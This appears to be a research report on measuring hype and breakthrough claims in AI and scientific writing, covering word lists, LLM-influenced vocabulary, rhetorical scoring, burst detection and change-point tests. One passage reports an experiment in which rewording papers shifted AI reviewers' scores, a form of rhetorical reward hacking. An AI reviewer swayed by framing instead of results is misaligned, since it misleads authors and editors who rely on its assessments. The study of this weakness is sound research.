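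Labelled sentences are an alternative to word lists. The study by Batalo and colleagues now has a larger version, published at the 2026 conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL). It covers 26 adjectives of novelty and rigour from the list of 139, with 50 sentences for each. Four annotators worked through six questions about each sentence:

1. Does the adjective express a positive judgement? In "first step" it doesn't, so the sentence is not hype.
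2. Is the adjective hyperbolic, like "revolutionary"? If so, the sentence is hype.
3. Could the writer remove it without changing the meaning? "We discovered a novel gene" is hype because any discovered gene is new, but "this treatment uses a novel approach" is not, because "novel" adds information.
4. Does another word strengthen it, as in "truly novel"?
5. Does it stand beside another promotional adjective?
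6. If the case is still unclear, is the rest of the sentence promotional?

The third question separates hype from novelty claims. "A novel approach" belongs on Kousha and Thelwall's list because it is a claim of novelty, but Batalo and colleagues would often label the same words as not hype. A researcher has to decide whether to count hype or novelty claims before choosing a lexicon.

The annotators at first agreed only moderately, with pairwise kappa between 0.30 and 0.52. After discussion they agreed on all but 30 of the 1,300 sentences. They labelled 917 of the 1,270 agreed sentences as hype, so counting every use of these adjectives as hype has a precision of 72% on this dataset.

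Precision could be far lower in a real corpus, because the dataset has the same number of sentences for each adjective, while authors use some adjectives more often than others. Suppose a corpus has 900 uses of "novel" and 100 of "revolutionary". In the earlier version of the study, 36% of the uses of "novel" and 100% of the uses of "revolutionary" were hype. At those rates, precision would be 68% on equal samples of the two words but 42% in this corpus, because 90% of the uses are of "novel".

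Batalo and colleagues then trained programs to label sentences and tested them on examples held back from training.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Call every sentence hype | 72% | 100% |
| Two experienced researchers without the guidelines | 89% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini with a broad definition of hype | 85% | 59% |
| DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the labels | 89% | 91% |

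The trained model removes many false matches but also misses a modest number of real ones. Its training data came from biomedical grant applications, so someone would have to label AI abstracts to find out whether it works on them. The dataset also covers only adjectives, so it has no examples of the noun "breakthrough".

### Words that wear out

A strong word loses force when everyone uses it. As Vinkers said in a comment quoted in The Scientist's *trending positively*, "If everything is 'robust' and 'novel,' then there is no distinction." Authors who want to stand out may then switch to a stronger or fresher word. When hype is measured with a fixed list of words, it appears to fall when authors abandon a listed word and to rise when they adopt one.

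AI writing tools seem to have sped up this turnover. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives the percentage of abstracts containing each of 80 terms in journals from the publisher MDPI. These are four of them:

| Term | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crucial | 3.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| innovative | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
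| robust | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| underscore | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

The share of "crucial" tripled in three years and then fell by a fifth in one year. The importance of research is unlikely to have changed that fast. More plausible causes are changes in the writing tools, or in authors' willingness to keep the words those tools often use.

The same source estimates a 54% probability that a language model influenced a given use of "innovative", and an 80% probability for "groundbreaking". These estimates match a simple calculation that attributes all growth in a term's use since 2021 to language models. That calculation would also attribute to language models any increase that came from researchers producing more groundbreaking work.

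Counting words in full papers instead of abstracts doesn't avoid the problem. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracks 20 words that became much more common after 2022. Between 2015 and 2025, their frequency rose 128% in arXiv abstracts and 131% in the body of the papers.

Words such as "underscore" can serve as a control because language models use them unusually often, but they don't imply novelty. If "breakthrough" rises in the same months and the same papers as "underscore", writing tools are the most likely cause. A rise in "breakthrough" without a rise in the control words would be more interesting, although it could still be hype. A more direct approach is to estimate how strongly an abstract is worded given its methods and results, as a rhetorical score does.

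### Counts of "breakthrough" in AI

Repeated searches found no published study that counts the word "breakthrough" in AI papers to test for discontinuities. The closest published work either counts the word in another field or studies AI breakthroughs without counting it.

In a supplementary check, Vinkers and colleagues counted "breakthrough", "cure", "miracle" and three other words in PubMed to test whether their choice of words had biased their main result. They found increases similar to those for their main list, but didn't compare these counts with any measure of medical progress. They accept that science may have improved enough to justify the stronger words, but consider exaggeration more likely.

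Evans (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studies how the diversity of ideas in AI changed after each major advance, from the 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet to large language models. The analysis takes these breakthroughs as given, so it can't show whether the wording of papers would have revealed them. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, ask whether AI research moves in jumps, but they measure the share of conference papers on each topic rather than the use of breakthrough or novelty words.

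The vagueness of the word "breakthrough" may be one reason for the gap. *Identifying potential breakthrough publications using refined citation analyses* (2015) reviews several definitions and finds them hard to turn into a measurement. One definition counts the most-cited 10% of papers in each field as breakthroughs. Under that rule, the share of breakthroughs is 10% every year however fast the field advances, so it can't reveal a jump in progress.

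### What a yes-or-no count loses

Sorting papers only by whether they claim a breakthrough discards information about how strong the claim is. Millar and colleagues acknowledge that their list gives "novel" the same weight as "revolutionary". Researchers can recover some of this information by reporting mild and strong words separately.

Counting these words also doesn't measure the size of each advance, even if every claim is true. A commenter on *question 5 the timeline hyperparameter*, an essay about forecasting advanced AI, gives the example of "Zeno's breakthrough", in which discoveries arrive faster and faster but each adds half as much knowledge as the one before.

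| Discovery | Time | Wait since the previous one | Knowledge added | Knowledge per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 (from the start) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 0.25 | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 0.20 | 1/16 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 0.17 | 1/32 | 0.19 |

If a breakthrough means at least 1/16 of a unit, the first five discoveries qualify and the count appears to accelerate. The sixth is too small to qualify, so progress seems to stop. Someone may then argue for lowering the threshold to 1/32, which restores the accelerating curve. The commenter adds that if each discovery were 99% of the size of the previous one, the same thing would happen more gradually, and lowering the threshold would be easier to excuse. A researcher who recorded sizes as well as dates would have seen the slowdown by the third discovery.

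## Separating strong wording from strong results

Authors may word an abstract strongly because they got strong results or because they like strong words. Counting how often abstracts use the word "breakthrough" doesn't separate these two reasons. Researchers can try to separate them by varying the wording while holding the results fixed, or by checking each claim against the results behind it.

In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) held the results fixed for each of 8,485 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. They calculated a rhetorical score for the wording of each abstract.

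### Thirty abstracts for one set of results

A language model extracted the methods, experiments and results from each paper and left out the narrative and references. A language model then used this material to write 30 new abstracts, each in the style of a different persona. The personas included types, such as a sleep-deprived PhD student or an overly cautious statistician, and well-known researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton. Each new abstract had to be within 15 words of the original's length.

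GPT-4o then compared pairs of abstracts of the same paper and picked the one in each pair that made the stronger, more sensational claims. It compared the personas with each other 8,700 times, which placed them on a scale from cautious to visionary. It then made another 254,550 comparisons, between every original abstract and the 30 persona versions of the same paper. A paper with a spectacular result doesn't score highly just for reporting it, because the persona versions report it too.

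The last step converts wins and losses into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from paired contests. Each abstract has a strength, π, and the model assumes that

probability that A is judged stronger than B = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B)

The rhetorical score is the natural logarithm of π. An abstract should therefore win 73% of comparisons with one that scores a point lower, and 88% with one that scores two points lower.

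In an example with invented figures, an abstract is compared with three personas whose scores are already known. It beats the cautious and neutral personas and loses to the visionary one. Its best-fitting score is about 1.1, because at that score its chances of winning the three comparisons add up to two, the number it won.

| Persona | Persona's score | Persona's strength (π) | Abstract's chance of winning at a score of 1.1 | Actual result |
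|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −2 | 0.14 | 96% | Win |
| Neutral | 0 | 1.00 | 75% | Win |
| Visionary | 2 | 7.39 | 29% | Loss |

If the abstract had won all three comparisons, no score would fit best, because a higher score would always fit slightly better. Qiu and colleagues handle this by assuming in advance that scores follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the middle.

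The procedure is indirect because simpler ones failed. According to *Measuring AI Hype*, MIDAS's summary of a talk by Qiu at the University of Michigan, Qiu first asked a language model to rate overstatement from 1 to 10, and most papers got a 2 or 3. She then asked it to write abstracts at graded levels of promotion. It could write very cautious and very promotional versions, but the intermediate ones were almost the same as the extremes. It varied its style much better when she asked it to imitate particular kinds of people.

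### How far to trust the score

People mostly agree with GPT-4o about which of two abstracts makes the stronger claims. Qiu and colleagues showed 69 pairs to 42 participants with computer science degrees, and the majority chose the same abstract as GPT-4o in 88.4% of them. But only 24 of the pairs included an abstract written by a paper's real authors, and the other 45 compared two personas, so the result is weaker evidence about real abstracts than the 88.4% suggests.

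The choice of personas has little effect on how the papers rank. When the researchers split the 30 personas at random into two groups of 15 and scored every paper with each group, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.89. The score is therefore consistent, although it may not measure what it is meant to measure.

Rhetorical scores have almost no correlation with the ratings that peer reviewers gave the same papers (−0.015). We would expect this if the method has removed the effect of the results' strength from the scores, and if reviewers judge the whole paper and ignore strong wording. However, each extra point in the rhetorical score was associated with about 24 more citations, after adjusting for reviewer ratings, subfield and year. An extra point in the average reviewer rating was associated with about 89 more.

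The citation result doesn't prove that bold wording earns citations. Reviewer ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, so authors who know their work is unusually good may write more boldly and be cited more for the work itself. Citation counts are also very uneven, so a few famous papers can greatly affect an average of raw citations.

A rhetorical score can't detect a discontinuity by itself. If authors described a real jump in proportion to its size, the persona abstracts would describe the same jump and the scores would stay flat. The score is useful alongside a word count. If the share of abstracts claiming a breakthrough doubles while rhetorical scores stay the same, the papers are probably reporting stronger results. If both rise together, at least some of the increase is style. This comparison assumes that each paper reports its results accurately, so it can't detect exaggeration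 in the results themselves.

### Did writing tools cause the rise?

Average rhetorical scores at ICLR fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. Qiu and colleagues attribute the rise largely to language models. Their evidence comes from a detector that estimates what fraction of the text in a group of papers a language model wrote. They sorted papers into ten equal groups by rhetorical score and ran the detector on each group. These are four of the ten:

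| Group of papers | Average score, 2017–2023 | Average score, 2024–2025 | Estimated model-written text, 2017–2023 | Estimated model-written text, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most weakly worded tenth | −3.7 | −3.5 | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| Fifth tenth | −1.3 | −0.9 | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| Eighth tenth | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 17.9% |
| Most strongly worded tenth | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.5% | 20.9% |

The detector probably doesn't mistake bold human writing for machine writing, since it found almost no model-written text in even the boldest tenth of the older papers. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for research grants. Removing 139 promotional words from the texts barely changed its estimates of language-model use, and the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.95 to 0.97.

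However, the link between bold wording and model use is weaker than the reported correlation of 0.904 suggests, because that correlation is between ten group averages, which hide most of the variation among individual papers. The estimates also fall slightly in four of the nine steps from one group to the next, although the caption to the full results describes a steady rise.

The average score rose by about 0.4 points between the two periods, from −0.97 to −0.56, and the detector attributes about 15% of the later text to language models. By a rough calculation from these published figures, if 15% of the later abstracts were fully model-written and nothing else changed, those abstracts would have to score 2.7 points higher than they otherwise would to account for the whole rise. But the detector attributed only 57% of the persona abstracts to a language model, on average, although a model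 wrote all of them. Correcting for this raises the estimate of model-written text to about 27% and lowers the required difference to 1.5 points.

The persona abstracts score about one point higher on average than the human-written abstracts of 2017–2023. If writing tools raise ordinary users' scores by the same amount, they explain between 40% and 65% of the rise. This estimate is rough because the researchers picked the personas to cover a wide range of styles, and authors who ask a model to polish a draft may get something quite different. The tools probably account for a substantial part of the increase, but not necessarily most of it.

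The rest could have several causes. Authors who already like bold claims may be more inclined to use writing tools. Applied subfields such as computer vision have higher rhetorical scores than theoretical ones, so a larger share of applied papers at the conference would also raise the average. Scores rose by about one point in the most strongly worded tenth of papers and by only 0.2 in the most weakly worded tenth. Heavy use of writing tools by some authors would produce this pattern, as would fiercer competition for attention among authors who were already the boldest.

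Using GPT-4o as the judge adds another uncertainty. If it mistakes the typical style of language models for strong claims, scores will rise as more authors use them, even if human readers notice no difference. It clearly doesn't always do this, because some personas score far below the average human author. A better test would have people compare abstracts from before and after 2023 with those of the same personas, using many more than 24 pairs.

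### Wider changes in wording

The change in wording extends well beyond one conference. Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’* (2025) covered an analysis of more than 820,000 arXiv abstracts and traced an increase in grandiose terms to the launch of ChatGPT. The underlying paper, *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), analyzed abstracts in computer science, physics and mathematics from 2014 to 2023.

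Their results are more mixed than the news report suggests. In samples of computer science abstracts, adjectives that ChatGPT uses often, such as "innovative" and "comprehensive", became 13% to 14% more common between 2022 and 2023. (The paper reports 12% for native English speakers, but its counts work out to 14%.) Superlatives such as "best", "highest" and "largest" became about 6% less common. Readers can check a superlative against a table of results, which they can't really do with "innovative". Authors may therefore have started to sound more promotional while making fewer claims that others could test.

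Authors can also strengthen a claim by deleting a word. "This method may improve accuracy" becomes bolder without "may", and no list of promotional words will register the change. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, tracked such hedging words in 638,937 preprints up to April 2026, about 403,000 of them in AI. They fitted each monthly series with the equation

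y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I + β₃T

Here t counts months from the start, and I switches from 0 to 1 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. T counts the months since then. β₁ is the trend before ChatGPT, β₂ is any immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend. Forecasters could fit the same equation to benchmark scores, where β₂ would indicate a discontinuity and β₃ an acceleration.

The trend in hedging turned downwards relative to its earlier course in AI, statistics and quantitative biology, and upwards in medicine. In AI, the slope changed by 1.3 standard deviations a year, measured against the variation before November 2022. Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute this change to language models, because their equation can only show when a trend changed, and many other things happened in AI at about the same time.

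### Rewording a paper without changing its results

Experiments can isolate the effect of wording more cleanly than trends can. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Two language models rewrote each paper in six ways and in two opposite directions, with instructions to preserve the methods and findings. Five other settings combined or repeated these changes, and five AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers.

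| What the rewriting changed | Average score change, stronger version | Average score change, weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophistication of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

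The framing of evidence and novelty affected scores most, and fancier vocabulary had almost no effect. For comparison, telling the AI reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points on average. Some reviewers gave lower scores when the wording was made stronger. The rewriting models could also edit captions, tables and the presentation of results, and the automatic checks mainly covered structural features such as citations and equations. Some of the effect may therefore come from small changes in content.

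Qiu and colleagues compared abstracts from different papers and found no correlation between their rhetorical scores and human reviewers' ratings. This doesn't contradict the experiment by Li and colleagues, who changed whole papers and measured the reactions of AI systems. However, the experiment raises a problem for anyone who uses review scores to control for quality. Bao and colleagues cite an estimate that language models substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of reviews at leading computer science conferences. As reviewers rely more on AI, their scores may partly reflect the wording that researchers want to separate from quality.

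### When promotional words accompany innovative work

Strong wording can carry information about the work it describes. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studied grant applications to three large funders, using the 139 promotional words from the NIH study by Millar and colleagues. In 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, each extra promotional word per 100 words was associated with 46% higher odds of funding and a 1.4-point increase in an innovativeness score, which is higher when an application cites unusual combinations of journals.

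The link with innovativeness is statistically clear but weak. The median application scored 8 points, and applications typically differed from that by about 6, so 1.4 points is too small to reveal much about any single one. Peng and colleagues also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, and software rated the resulting text less positive, but this doesn't show how human reviewers would react. They stress that their findings may not apply to papers, where researchers have to report what they did rather than what they hope to do.

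Even a strong link between promotional wording and innovativeness across applications wouldn't explain a trend over time. Peng and colleagues note that promotional words in funded NIH applications rose from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million between 1985 and 2020, or 0.7 extra words per 100. Multiplying that increase by 1.4 would give an estimated rise in innovativeness of about one point. But promotional wording could have increased just as much with no change in innovativeness if all applicants had adopted a more promotional style.

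The applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation date from 2015 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, while the sharp rise in rhetorical scores came afterwards. Both findings could therefore be right, since promotional wording may have been a weak sign of innovative work when authors chose the words themselves and an even weaker one once anyone could get them from a tool.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) examined manuscripts from three preprint archives. It found that among papers written without language models, those with more promotional wording were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed venue, but among assisted papers they were less likely to. Publication is only a rough measure of quality, and reviewers may dislike prose that sounds machine-written. The reversal also doesn't mean that assisted papers are worse overall. *LLM assisted writing deserves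 empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that assistance isn't simply a marker of lower quality.

If the meaning of promotional wording has changed, forecasters can't use its old relationship with innovation to interpret new papers. Suppose that 20% of papers used to be strongly worded, and that 30% of those and 20% of the rest were innovative, making 22% of all papers innovative. Writing tools then raise the strongly worded share to 50%. A forecaster using the old rates would estimate that 25% of papers are now innovative, even if the true figure is still 22%.

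### Splitting a rise in breakthrough claims

A researcher who can identify assisted abstracts can calculate how much they contribute to a trend. Suppose 1.0% of AI abstracts claimed a breakthrough before the tools existed, and 1.5% do now. Authors used the tools for 20% of the current abstracts, and 3.5% of those claim a breakthrough, compared with 1.0% of the rest:

(20% × 3.5%) + (80% × 1.0%) = 0.7% + 0.8% = 1.5%

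The overall share has risen by half, although unassisted authors make the claim no more often than before. The table compares this invented case with others.

| Case | Assisted abstracts | Claim rate, assisted | Claim rate, unassisted | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tools | 0% | none | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Some authors use the tools | 20% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Half of abstracts are assisted | 50% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 2.25% |
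| Claims rise among all authors | 20% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The last case has the same overall share as the second, but it would fit a real jump in AI much better, because authors make more claims whether or not they use the tools. It could also reflect a general fashion for bold claims, so a forecaster would still need performance data.

This calculation depends on a detector that identifies assisted abstracts accurately. If 200 of 1,000 abstracts in the second case are assisted and the detector misses half of those, it counts 900 abstracts as unassisted, and 1.28% of them claim a breakthrough. Unassisted authors would then appear to claim breakthroughs 28% more often than before, even though their actual rate hadn't changed.

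The calculation also can't show that the tools caused the extra claims. If researchers who now use the tools had always claimed breakthroughs in 3.5% of their abstracts, the overall share would have been 1.5% even before the tools existed. Comparing each author's abstracts before and after adopting a tool would help settle this. Authors who don't use the tools will become harder to find for comparison, since *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports that assistance is already the norm in biomedicine.

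### Checking claims against results

None of these methods establishes whether a paper's results justify its claims, so someone has to examine the results. In AI, the natural place to start is the claim that a model is "state of the art", which authors usually support with an average score across several datasets. The three tests Oh applied to leaderboards would also work on a single paper's results table.

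Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on one dataset and loses by 1 point on each of four others. Model A's average is 1.2 points higher.

| Test | What it measures | Passes if | Model A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Average lead divided by its variation across datasets | Above 0.2 | 0.24 | Pass |
| Consistency | Share of datasets on which the model wins | Above 60% | 20% | Fail |
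| Stability | Share of datasets whose removal would reverse the ranking | Above 20% | 20% | Fail |

Model A's authors could accurately write that it has the best average, but many readers would expect a model described as "state of the art" to usually win.

Oh found that the share of comparisons failing at least one of three tests ranged from 39% on a well-known language-model benchmark to 75% on a forecasting benchmark. Lack of consistency alone affected 21% to 60% of comparisons. On the language-model benchmark, failures were most common among the top ten models, where authors are most likely to claim the state of the art. Using more of the benchmark's 57 subjects didn't reduce the failures.

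A model can pass all three tests and still represent little progress if its authors compared it with weak competitors. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues showed how serious this problem can be in *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), a review of 81 papers on shrinking neural networks by removing some of their parts. The papers shared so few benchmarks and measures that the reviewers found it hard to compare the methods or to say how far the field had come in three decades. The review describes pruning research in 2020, and other areas of AI may have better standards.

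To find out whether breakthrough claims have become less reliable, a researcher could take a random sample of them from each year and check each claim against the paper's own results and the best competing method available at the time. Reviewers should judge the results without seeing the abstract's wording. With 100 claims from each year, the margin of error is up to ten percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a drop from 80% to 50% in the share of claims that hold up, but not a drop from 80% to 75%.

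## Finding sudden rises in research topics and keywords

The topics of papers are harder to inflate than the adjectives in them, because researchers can call any result a breakthrough but can't publish on a topic without doing at least some work on it. A burst is a period in which a term's share of the literature is much higher than normal. Before treating a burst as a possible sign of a jump in AI, an analyst has to rule out random variation and steady growth. The common methods are good at ruling out random variation but bad at ruling out steady growth.

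### Telling a burst from noise

If a keyword normally appears in 1% of papers and each month has 1,000 papers, an average month has 10 papers with the keyword. Even if the true share stays at 1%, chance produces 18 or more in about 1.4% of months, so a 60-month series is more likely than not to contain at least one such month. Simple rules could easily flag it. *TrendNets* (2019), which maps research trends from pairs of words that appear together, uses two such rules as baselines. One flags any period when the frequency is above a fixed threshold, and the other flags any period when it has risen by more than a fixed amount since the previous period.

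The standard alternative comes from Jon Kleinberg's *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (2002). The two-state version of the method assumes that a keyword is always in either a normal state or a burst state. The normal share, p₀, is the keyword's average share over the whole series. The burst share, p₁, is a multiple of p₀, and Kleinberg used double for conference papers. Each month has a penalty for each state, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability of that month's count given that state's share. Entering the burst state adds a penalty of γ ln n, where n is the number of months and γ is a parameter usually set to 1. Leaving it adds no penalty. A program then finds the sequence of states with the lowest total penalty.

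If r of a month's d papers contain the keyword, calling the month a burst improves the fit by

gain = r ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) + (d − r) ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))

For the month with 18 mentions, this is 18 × ln 2 + 982 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99), or 12.5 − 10.0 = 2.5. Entering the burst state requires a total above ln 60, about 4.1, so one such month is not enough, but two in a row total 5.0 and trigger a burst. The table shows other patterns, with 10 mentions in every month not listed.

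| Mentions in successive months | Total gain | Result with an entry cost of 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.5 | No burst |
| 18, 18 | 5.0 | Burst of two months |
| 18, 10, 18 | 1.9 | No burst |
| 18, 18, 10, 18, 18 | 6.9 | One burst of five months |
| 21 | 4.6 | Burst of one month |

In the fourth row, the program keeps the ordinary month inside the burst because the penalty for entering a burst would apply twice if it were split in two. The last row shows that false alarms remain possible. A keyword with a constant 1% share has about a 9% chance of reaching 21 mentions in at least one of 60 months, so an analyst who tracks 1,000 such keywords should expect about 90 to burst by chance.

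Kleinberg ranks bursts by weight, which is the total gain over the burst. Weight reflects both the size of a rise and the strength of the evidence for it. If 36 of 2,000 papers contain the keyword, the share is the same 1.8% as before, but the gain doubles to 5.0 and one month is enough to trigger a burst. As conferences grow, smaller changes in share can trigger bursts.

The method also treats steady growth as a burst, so a burst is not necessarily a discontinuity. For example, if the keyword's share climbed in a straight line from 0.2% to 1.8% over the 60 months, averaging 1%, the method would report a burst from month 47 to the end, although the growth never sped up.

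### Reading bursts in CiteSpace

Many analysts know Kleinberg's method through CiteSpace, a program that maps the literature of a field. According to its *Citation Burst* help page, CiteSpace can find bursts in keywords, phrases from titles and abstracts, citations to a particular paper, and the output of an author, institution or country. It draws a timeline for each item and marks the burst with a red segment.

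A keyword burst indicates a fast-growing topic, and a citation burst indicates that a paper has attracted unusual attention, but neither is enough to identify the cause. CiteSpace's *4.3 Interpret Results* uses terrorism research from 1996 to 2003 as its worked example. Among articles published after the September 2001 attacks, one from 2001 has the strongest citation burst. The article probably drew much of this attention because of the attacks, whatever its scientific merit.

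Users can also find more bursts by lowering γ, or fewer by raising the minimum duration. In the example above, halving γ to 0.5 cuts the entry cost to about 2.0, so the single month with 18 mentions becomes a burst. A list of "strongest bursts" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports its settings and shows that the main results hold under other reasonable settings.

### Change-point tests

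A change-point test looks for a date at which the keyword's share changed, without the analyst choosing the date. One common version, CUSUM (cumulative sum), compares the running total of mentions with the total expected if the share had been constant throughout. In Milošević and Perovic (2026), in *Change-point analysis of textual data*, the gap after month k is

d_k = C_k − (M_k ÷ M_T) × C_T

Here C_k is the number of mentions up to month k and M_k is the amount of text up to then. C_T and M_T are the totals for the whole series. For a single keyword, the test statistic is the largest value over all months of

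d_k² ÷ [π(1 − π) × M_k(M_T − M_k) ÷ M_T]

where π is the overall share. Milošević and Perovic measure text in words, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with papers. If the share is 1% for 40 months and 2% for the last 20, the overall share is 1.33%. By month 40, a constant share would have produced 533 mentions, but there are only 400. The statistic is about 101. With one keyword, a value of around 9 is enough to reject a constant share at the usual 5% level, if the test ignores possible dates in the first and last 15% of the papers.

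The keyword whose share climbs steadily from 0.2% to 1.8% also scores about 100. The test correctly detects that the share changed, but an analyst would be wrong to report a sudden change at the midpoint.

Fitting a straight line to each series distinguishes the one that doubles from the steady one. For the series that doubles, the best line predicts about 15 mentions in month 40 and 16 in month 41, but the actual numbers are 10 and 20. The steady series has no such gap. The equation that Hubarava and Ineichen fitted to hedging words has separate terms for a jump and a change in trend, but the analyst has to supply the date of the change.

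Milošević and Perovic designed their test for fields in which the number of papers keeps growing. A monthly share based on 100 papers is much noisier than one based on 1,000, so a test that gives every month equal weight can mistake early noise for change. Words also cluster within documents (an abstract about robots may use "robot" four times), so they recommend shuffling whole documents rather than individual words to estimate how large the statistic gets by chance. They applied the test to 68,542 abstracts from 2007 to 2025 in arXiv's statistical machine learning category and found several changes in word use.

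Some programs return as many change points as an analyst requests. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) tracked the mix of 17 topics in Reddit discussions of AI in education. Two methods that need the number of change points in advance returned as many as requested, up to five. A third, PELT, adds a change point only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty, and it found none at any penalty tested. The paper concludes that the discussion drifted gradually, but its main analysis still divides the period at two of the requested change points. This division is reasonable for describing phases but would be misleading as evidence of jumps.

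### Topic jumps in AI papers

In an early count of AI topics for MIT Technology Review, Hao (2019) examined the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in arXiv's "artificial intelligence" section up to 18 November 2018. Hao found that machine learning replaced systems built from hand-written rules by the early 2000s, neural networks overtook other forms of machine learning in the early 2010s, and reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, rose a few years later. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" had some of the largest falls, while "data", "network" and "performance" had some of the largest rises. Hao cautions that these papers are only a fraction of the field's work. Some of the shift towards machine learning could also have come from its researchers joining arXiv later than logicians did.

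Khanbayov and Kurban used a more consistent corpus of 80,814 papers accepted by five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. In their terms, a topic undergoes a "topical phase transition" when it stays marginal for years and then surges at several conferences within one to three years. Their main examples are large language models and diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. They mostly report raw counts, but readers can calculate each topic's share of papers from their yearly totals.

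| Year | All papers | "Language model" papers | Share | Diffusion model papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 | under 3.9% | 128 | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 7.8% | 757 | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 14,399 | not given | not given | 1,696 | 11.8% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 18.8% | 2,101 | 10.6% |

Both topics surged. But the number of diffusion papers rose by almost a quarter in 2025 while their share fell, so someone looking only at raw counts would miss that the diffusion surge had stopped.

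Khanbayov and Kurban present reinforcement learning as a comparison case that grew smoothly, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. But its share of papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%, so nearly all of this growth came from the conferences getting larger. Their data also begin after the rise that Hao reported, so the topic's growth may look smooth only because the series starts too late. They report no change-point test for any of these topics, so "phase transition" describes the shape of the curves and is not a statistical finding.

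### Predicting which topics will surge

Khanbayov and Kurban also looked for an early-warning sign. They flag a topic if it meets four conditions:

1. It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
2. It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two yearly intervals.
3. It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
4. It had between 5 and 300 papers that year.

They set these thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to the 223 topics with at least 10 papers in 2022. They then checked which topics "exploded" (at least tripled their yearly paper count by 2025).

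| | Exploded | Did not explode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The sign has some predictive value. About 27% of flagged topics exploded, compared with 7% of the others, but the sign missed 11 of the 30 explosions. Predicting explosions from the sign would have produced 63 errors, counting both false alarms and misses, while predicting that no topic would explode would have produced 30. Khanbayov and Kurban call it a screening tool, which seems right, because it can help shorten a reading list but can't support a confident forecast about any one topic.

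The test is also easier than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban apply their relative threshold to raw counts, so it still depends on the growth of the field, although they say it doesn't. The conferences published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could triple while its share rose by only about a third. The thresholds came from early data, but the choice of conditions drew on five known successes, including large language models, whose surge falls in the test period. A fairer test is under way, since they also applied the conditions to 2025 data and flagged 126 topics, among them reasoning, AI agents and world models (systems that predict how an environment will change). If the old success rate holds, about 34 of these should explode.

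*Predicting the Rise and Fall of Scientific Topics* (Prabhakaran, Hamilton and colleagues, 2016) used the role a topic plays in papers, instead of its past growth, to predict whether it would rise or fall. The study analyzed 2.4 million abstracts from 1991 to 2010 in biochemistry, applied physics, physical chemistry and neuroscience. A program trained on abstracts with author-labelled sections divided each abstract into parts such as background, methods and results, and the study measured how often each topic appeared in each part. Topics treated as methods tended to grow, while those treated as results tended to decline. In neuroscience, for example, opioid research already appeared often in results and background early in the period, and its share of papers then fell.

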